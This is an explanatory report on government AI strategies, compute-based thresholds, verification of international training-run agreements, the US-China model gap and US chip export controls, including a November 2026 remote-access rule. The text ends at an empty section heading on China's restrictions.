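# Government Positions on Frontier AI, Chip Controls and the Verification of Training Runs

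## What is a frontier training run, and what would be verified?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies build them, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, warns that competition over frontier AI could become an arms race.

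A government has three separate choices. It can build frontier models, through its own laboratories or companies on its soil, or leave that to others. It can use export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods abroad) to try to deny other countries the chips needed to build them. And it can accept verification, which means letting outsiders check whether it keeps an agreement.

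A government can build frontier AI or not, deny chips to other countries or not, and admit inspectors or not. That makes eight combinations, and a government could hold any of them without contradicting itself. A country with a leading AI company can withhold chips from a rival whether or not it opens its own data centres to inspectors. A country with no frontier developer can also deny chips if one of its firms makes something chip factories need. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. A country that neither builds frontier AI nor denies chips may still refuse inspectors, perhaps because its army keeps AI chips somewhere it does not want foreigners to see.

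Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that export controls make verification easier, because they leave fewer governments with enough chips to matter. Verification may also reduce the need for export controls. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the seller's government would have less need to ban sales to whole countries if it could check what buyers do with exported chips.

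### Training and inference

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The numbers are arbitrary at first, so the output is noise. The developer's computers feed the model a passage of text, compare its guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat these steps over an enormous body of text, and the whole computation is called a training run.

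Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Further rounds of training, called post-training, then teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or work through hard problems step by step. In this field, "compute" means computing capacity or the amount of computation a task uses. According to Epoch AI, pre-training still took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act.

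Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He adds that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A state that had trained a dangerous model could delete it and still have no good way to prove to a rival that no copy survived. Most proposed agreements therefore focus on the training run, which is big and slow, and try to act before there is a file to copy.

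### The arithmetic of a large run

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, is a FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. (US export rules rate chips by a related measure, total processing performance, which also counts the bit length of the numbers.) The total follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

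Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from one another.

Analysts usually measure AI capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. It would complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 1.26 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 146 days, while a single H100 would need about 40,000 years.

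This example is a calculation and does not reconstruct any actual run. Its scale comes from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited that estimate in September 2025 as the largest then known. Epoch AI estimates that the real run took 246 million H100-hours, while the example uses about 350 million. The two figures would agree if utilisation had been nearer 57 percent. Epoch AI relies on xAI's public statements, which it says are often vague, so its estimate is a guide only to the order of magnitude.

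A run's electricity use can be estimated from its chip-hours. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. In Epoch's calculation, the other hardware in the data centre roughly doubles that, cooling and power conversion add a fifth, and average draw is about three quarters of the peak. This gives nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip and a total of 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4. Epoch estimates that the run cost $490 million. The cluster in the example would draw about 128 megawatts continuously for five months, which would be hard to hide from a power company.

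Developers could in principle use fewer chips and wait longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but that runs beyond roughly nine months are not worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, gets more for the same money. Growth in compute beyond that point has to come from more or faster chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Using that number in the formula, at the same 40 percent, shortens the 146-day run to about ten days, so an inspector who came once a year could miss it entirely.

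### Compute as a proxy, and where it fails

Governments already write compute thresholds into law. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). Both rules use the number of operations as a proxy for the model's capabilities, which governments care about but find much harder to measure.

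*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, argues for governing AI through compute. Large clusters are detectable. Chips are physical, so a government can count and withhold them, while data and algorithms are easily copied. Few firms supply the chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into them. Epoch AI stresses that compute also has a practical advantage. A developer decides roughly how much to use before the run begins, and an auditor can check the amount afterwards, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists.

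Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but the relationship is only approximate. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their scores on standard tests. For models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It did not apply the method to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it suspected that the relationship was different for them.

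As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less compute to reach. Barnett's survey reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half years at the slowest rate, and within one year at the fastest. A fixed compute limit therefore permits more capable models every year, and a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to keep falling.

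Post-training has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new reasoning techniques, which by its rough estimate let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Fine-tuning another developer's finished model typically takes less than 1 percent of the original pre-training compute, according to an estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

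Governments must also decide which operations to count. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the large model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Epoch AI notes that current rules typically count only the compute used to train the small model. Developers also train models on text written by other models. The EU counts the compute used to generate that text, but the US order did not. Two governments could therefore agree to the same limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but count different operations toward it.

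Inference is the widest gap, because a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer can do more without extra training, and the thresholds in the EU Act and the US order do not count this. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute when it runs. Hardware is also shifting toward inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous uses of inference need a great many chips, they will take place in the large clusters that inspectors would be watching anyway.

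Epoch AI defends compute only as a way to choose which models to scrutinize, because frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing where spending is highest. That seems about right, and it is a much more modest use of compute than capping capability. But the record raises some doubt about even this use. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after the estimate and after several generations of stronger models. Either developers built those models without a larger run, or larger runs took place that outsiders had not counted. A limit that relies on what developers choose to publish would work poorly in either case.

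### The claims an agreement would rest on

Negotiators could write many different rules. Baker and colleagues list regular tests for dangerous capabilities, a halt to the development of a model while its risks are unmanageable, disclosure of all frontier models, shared access to the best ones, and limits on military models. Checking any of these rules would mostly mean finding out which models, data and code ran on a large number of chips. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips over several months, which would exclude universities and home computers. Verifiers would need to check four claims.

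1. The chips are where the state says they are, and it has no others. Scher and Thiergart would follow the chips from the factory and not rely on finding secret data centres, partly because several modest sites can work together on one run.
2. No run exceeded the limit. Nobody can observe the absence of a run, so the proof has to be an account: add up everything the chips could have done, subtract the work that inspectors have confirmed, and show that too little remains for a violation. The margin is thin. A run of Grok 4's size would occupy Colossus 2 for less than 3 percent of a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent of its capacity to rule one out.
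3. A declared run was done as declared, with the stated code, data and amount of compute. Without this check a state could enter a forbidden training run in the books as ordinary service to customers.
4. A model underwent the agreed tests, and the model that inspectors tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of such tests is young, so a perfectly genuine result may still reveal little about the danger.

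The list follows a scheme that Baker and colleagues designed so that, if every claim in it is true, compliance follows logically, because all declared uses of large-scale compute obey the rules and there are no undeclared uses. Researchers still work within this scheme. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method meant to show that a data centre performed only its declared work, but not whether that work was allowed.

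The claims show compliance only if all of them are true, so a state that wants to cheat will fake whichever is easiest. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten and a hidden data centre two times in ten. The state would build the hidden data centre, so the whole system's chance of detecting cheating is two in ten. Baker and colleagues use the chance of detecting the easiest violation as a rule of thumb for the whole system, but note that this does not account for a state that commits small violations in several places at once.

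Some claims are missing from the list because nobody knows how to check them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party, and that even developers struggle to establish many properties of their own models. Even for claims that inspectors could check, a state may have to reveal a military site to show where its chips are, or give someone access to the code and weights to show what a run did. The Board calls this the transparency–security trade-off, and warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal something a state needs to keep secret.

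## Which governments are pursuing frontier AI?

As far as outsiders know, no government has trained a frontier model itself. Companies train them, and the leading companies are in the United States and China. The two countries account for about 65 percent of world investment in AI and its supply chain, according to World Economic Forum and Bain figures in Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026). Some other governments pay for a national developer or for large data centres. The rest mainly try to secure access to what American and Chinese companies build.

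### The United States

The US government leaves frontier AI development to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and tries to keep them ahead of China. The Trump administration set out this strategy in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, promising lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and federal land to build them on. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the administration prefers to shield the industry from any regulation, and that Trump has tried to stop individual states from regulating it. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

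These sums are small next to what the companies spend. Chatham House cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for worldwide capital spending in 2026 by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted plans for about $725 billion from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone. The US government therefore has little need to finance frontier AI, and it helps most by providing land, granting permits and not imposing rules.

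The US government's Action Plan requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the standards agency NIST, to publish evaluations of frontier models from China and assess the state of international competition.

American officials openly say they want to stay ahead. Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). When the Chinese model Kimi K3 did well in July 2026, White House adviser David Sacks argued that the country must not slow development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese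 AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

### China

China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses more on using AI than inventing it, and sets targets for adoption by businesses and the public. Xi Jinping has also called for self-reliance in AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

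China's AI industry looks more like a crowded market than a state project, so Chatham House's contrast between "state-directed" Chinese laboratories and private American companies seems too simple. Z.ai, one of the strongest Chinese developers, was founded in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July, on 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Chinese companies offer more than 1,100 language models and are fighting a price war that may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst said in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

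The Chinese state intervenes more than the American one. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Beijing also treats data as a strategic national asset. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian warns that foreigners often mistake the ambitions in such policies for achievements. She points out that China's specialised training data industry is still at a very early stage, despite what the central government has signalled.

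The usual figures for AI spending count different things, so it is hard to say which government spends more. Chatham House puts China's AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and that of the United States at $110 billion, but the US figure covers only private investment.

### How far China trails

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are lags, meaning how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. The estimated lag depends on which tests are used and whether developers could prepare for them.

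The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of four months. That comparison does not sort models by country, but if the best open-weight model was Chinese throughout, as it was in most of the tests below, Chinese models trailed on this index by at most four months on average.

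Epoch AI's data also show how little compute some Chinese developers have needed. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145 on the index. Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored 147, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/120 of its rough estimate for Grok. The difference would still be wide even if the Grok estimate were far off. Kimi's training used less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a treaty with the same limit would have permitted it.

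CAISI finds a longer lag than four months. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did somewhat better. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI combines the test results using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates task difficulty and model ability together.

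CAISI's individual scores explain much of the disagreement between measures:

- On a public set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100.
- On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 stood roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote. CAISI does not publish PortBench, so developers cannot train for it.

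Developers have good reason to tune their models to public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that benchmark scores directly affect the share prices of Chinese AI companies, and that many companies everywhere buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. This is a reason to discount the smallest estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, using LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But a percentage difference near the top of a scale is a poor measure of how many months separate the models, and only three of the 15 best models on LiveBench were Chinese.

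CAISI's weakness is that it belongs to one of the competitors. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that it found a widening gap in May 2026 while the private firm Artificial Analysis found a steady one. By late November, the Artificial Analysis index, which also covers a wide range of benchmarks, showed a large American lead. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. However, Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, so the November scores are not directly comparable with those from the summer. Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

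Several widely quoted estimates of how far open models lag cover only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on hacking tasks, but Tom's Hardware reports the result as a gap in "intelligence". The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV presents this as a general finding. Cyber results matter to governments because they fear attacks, but the same lag may not hold for science or ordinary office work.

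Most of the broad evidence from 2026 is consistent with Chinese models being four to eight months behind American ones. It is less clear whether the lag is growing, because the measures show different trends and two of the sharpest changes come from a public test and a revised index. All of the measures depend on the models that developers let others test. If American companies withhold their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between the laboratories is larger than any of these measures show.

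Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips abroad and American companies make their models harder to copy. Qian also thinks that China's main constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and developers can do little with power if they lack chips. She also doubts that China is winning back its scientists. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

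### Governments that back a national developer

The European Union has the largest plan outside the two leaders. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to raise €200 billion, including €150 billion from companies, according to TechTarget's *The €200B gamble*. The plan sets aside €20 billion for five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If the chips were three times as fast as an H100, the five sites together would match Colossus 2's current computing power.

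The EU describes the plan as a challenge to American and Chinese dominance, so it aims at the frontier as well as at independence. Independence will be hard to achieve because the chips come overwhelmingly from American suppliers. Europe also lacks a developer at the frontier. Its best-known AI developer is the French company Mistral, whose Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had 147. According to Chatham House, France and Germany have tried to help such companies by lobbying for the EU AI Act to regulate them less strictly.

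The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI lists both countries for DeepMind's Gemini models. The British government said in January 2025 that the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", but Chatham House finds that it has concentrated on attracting American investment. The government's own strength is in testing. In 2023 it gave its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than a major laboratory spends in a week.

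India's programme is easier to judge because the government has published its spending and its models. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, or a little over $1 billion, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The four American companies above plan to spend that much in less than a day. About 44 percent of the budget goes to computing capacity and 19 percent to foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. By June 2026 the mission had more than 45,000 graphics processors for shared use, and 237 projects had received subsidised computing time by August.

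India unveiled three models under the programme in 2026. The largest, EKA-1 by the Bengaluru company Socket AI, has 26 billion parameters and learned from 7.5 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2.6 × 10¹⁰) × (7.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1/400 of the estimate for Grok 4. EKA-1 can reason, write code and run on computers with no internet connection, which suits a government that wants to keep its data at home. ZenteiQ trained the two smaller models on Google's chips in Google's cloud. The Indian government says it wants "technological sovereignty", and on this evidence it is pursuing independence rather than the frontier. It seems to regard semiconductors as the bigger task, with commitments of 1.64 trillion rupees for 12 projects, nearly 16 times the budget of the AI mission.

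In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams led by domestic companies to compete for state-funded chips, and asked them to build models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones. Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic computing capacity in December 2024, and Japan subsidises computing time for its developers.

The Gulf monarchies come closest to building AI themselves. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon models, which are well short of the frontier. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to host a very large data-centre campus, and Saudi Arabia set up an AI company, Humain, under its sovereign wealth fund.

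Much of this spending goes to American companies. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report on "sovereign AI", the name that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI use for products they market as offering national control. The Stanford researchers argue that buyers gain more control over where their data is stored and which law applies, but not over the underlying technology. Jensen Huang promoted the idea around the world as chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that such projects need. Some control is better than none, particularly for a hospital or an army, but a state that trains a national model on American chips in an American cloud remains subject to American export policy.

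### Governments that mainly want access

Most developing countries have no frontier developer and depend on technology from the United States or China. Chatham House says many of them put access to infrastructure, data and computing ahead of writing their own rules.

Several African governments want more than access, at least on paper. *Sovereign AI*, an ICTworks polemic against the idea, gives examples. Egypt's draft policy aims for more than 250 local AI companies. Nigeria wants to depend less on foreign computing services, but lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among those who helped write its strategy. Kenya admits that reliance on foreign money may limit the autonomy of its AI industry. South Africa had to withdraw a draft policy after the AI tools used to write it invented some of the citations. These documents suggest that the governments know they are dependent and have not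 yet found the money to change that. This is a better reading than ICTworks' own, which treats the documents as proof that independence is a fantasy.

The table gives the position of each government as of December 2026. In the rows for national developers, "leading" means leading in that country.

| Government | Leading developer | State role | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Lets companies build; offers land, permits, contracts and light regulation | Keep the lead over China |
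| China | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Lets companies build, but steers them; supports domestic chips | Become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030; self-reliance |
| European Union | Mistral | Shares the cost of large data centres with companies | Challenge American and Chinese dominance; independence |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | Tests models; attracts American investment | Be a maker of AI |
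| India | Socket AI, ZenteiQ | Pays for shared chips and national models | Technological sovereignty |
| South Korea | Teams led by domestic companies | Runs a competition for state-funded chips | Reach 95 percent of leading models' performance |
| Canada, Japan | Cohere (Canada), SoftBank (Japan) | Fund computing for domestic developers | Domestic capability |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Technology Innovation Institute (UAE), Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Own developers and back large data centres | Become world centres of AI |
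| Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt | None at the frontier | Seek foreign investment and partners | Access, with less dependence on foreign suppliers |

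## Who restricts AI chips, and how do the controls work?

The United States has the widest controls on AI chips, even though factories in Taiwan make nearly all the leading chips. Its export rules cover goods shipped from America and many goods that other countries make with American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip with no American parts that never enters the United States can still need an American licence if its makers used American design software or equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and grants the licences.

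### From the 2022 controls to the H200 sales

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The original limit depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so a manufacturer could comply by slowing that exchange. A year later BIS switched to performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, because buyers were shipping chips on to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the controls' purpose as keeping China from modernising its military. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

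The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, from the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. The exceptions included exports to 18 allies and partners and small orders from any country not under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

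These rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling China chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. It used to presume that it would deny these sales, but now decides case by case. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, does not. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets strict conditions. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the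 chips in the United States before export. The buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. The government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at about the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The better chips remained off limits, as did sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). But a Chinese company could apparently rent time legally on chips that somebody else owned abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to serve this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

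### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, while other law firms count 22.

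Suppose that a data centre in Spain orders 5,000 H100s and intends to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. That is 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. The obvious ways around the rule do not help:

- If the data centre divides the 1,000 chips between two sites that share work as a single system, BIS counts them together as "linked data centres".
- If it rents them to a Singaporean company that trains models for the Chinese one, the licence requirement still applies.
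- If it will not tell the supplier who its customers are and who owns them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.
- If it finds the Chinese customer only after the chips arrive, the change of use itself needs a licence, even though the chips never move.

Data centres that already rent this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten warns that this exemption contradicts the rule's preamble, under which such services will need a licence after 90 days.

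The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the site will rent more than the limit to Chinese companies. The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms, under which preapproved organisations are exempt and other applications carry a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

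The rule also addresses Chinese companies that design their own chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. Factories must now get a licence to export certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also disrupts Israeli designers, who cannot qualify as "authorised" and need specific approval.

The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, its exception for small orders and its control on model weights. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so it still has jurisdiction over chips that foreign companies build into their own servers.

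It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all this. It used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It now claims that a 2023 control on exports "for an entity" in a restricted country always applied if such a company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have good reason to complain.

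### What the limit allows

According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s or 334 B200s to exceed 12 million TPP. Under the formula for the size of a training run, 758 H100s at 40 percent utilisation perform 758 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The times in the table are calculated from this rate and do not describe real runs.

| Size of run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
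| Kimi K2 Thinking (estimate) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 1.1 years |
| Reporting threshold in the revoked US order | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| Grok 4 (rough estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The limit clearly rules out renting enough chips for the largest known run. It would not have stopped Moonshot AI from training Kimi K2 Thinking on rented chips just below the threshold, at a data centre large enough that Moonshot was not its main user. A developer who can train with 8-bit numbers might also need half the time, because an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on them as on 16-bit numbers. The chip's TPP stays the same because the bit length halves.

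A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It could not combine the chips for one large training run without linking the data centres, but it could use them for separate experiments or to serve customers. National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have not left the country. On its face, the rule would let a Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia rent the same kind in Texas.

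### The other suppliers

American controls would achieve less if other countries sold China what it needs to make its own chips. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and BIS then extended its rules, apparently to match them. In December 2024 BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment if it contains any American chip. BIS presumes that all such equipment does, so, according to Mondaq, the rule covers virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls, but not from South Korea.

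South Korea's main role is in memory. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the US rules restrict its sale to China. Taiwan matters because TSMC would manufacture many of the chips covered by the new rule on designers. In June 2025 Taiwan also began requiring its companies to get a licence before exporting to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

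The United States has tried to organise its partners through Pax Silica, which it founded in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to secure technology supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which those six countries signed with the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry relies on. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

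The declaration seems to be more a statement of intent than a system of controls. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign it, although ASML and TSMC are probably the two suppliers that China would find hardest to replace. Signing it did not earn much trust from Washington either, since BIS announced the licence requirement for Singapore and the rule that disrupts Israeli chip designers the next day.

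The countries that host the data centres have less influence. Singapore said it was studying the rule, which could end the region's data-centre boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). A few days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). This would help Malaysia show that chips have stayed in the country, but not who uses them. Malaysia has good reason to show this because the Commerce Department has threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting.

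### China's restrictions

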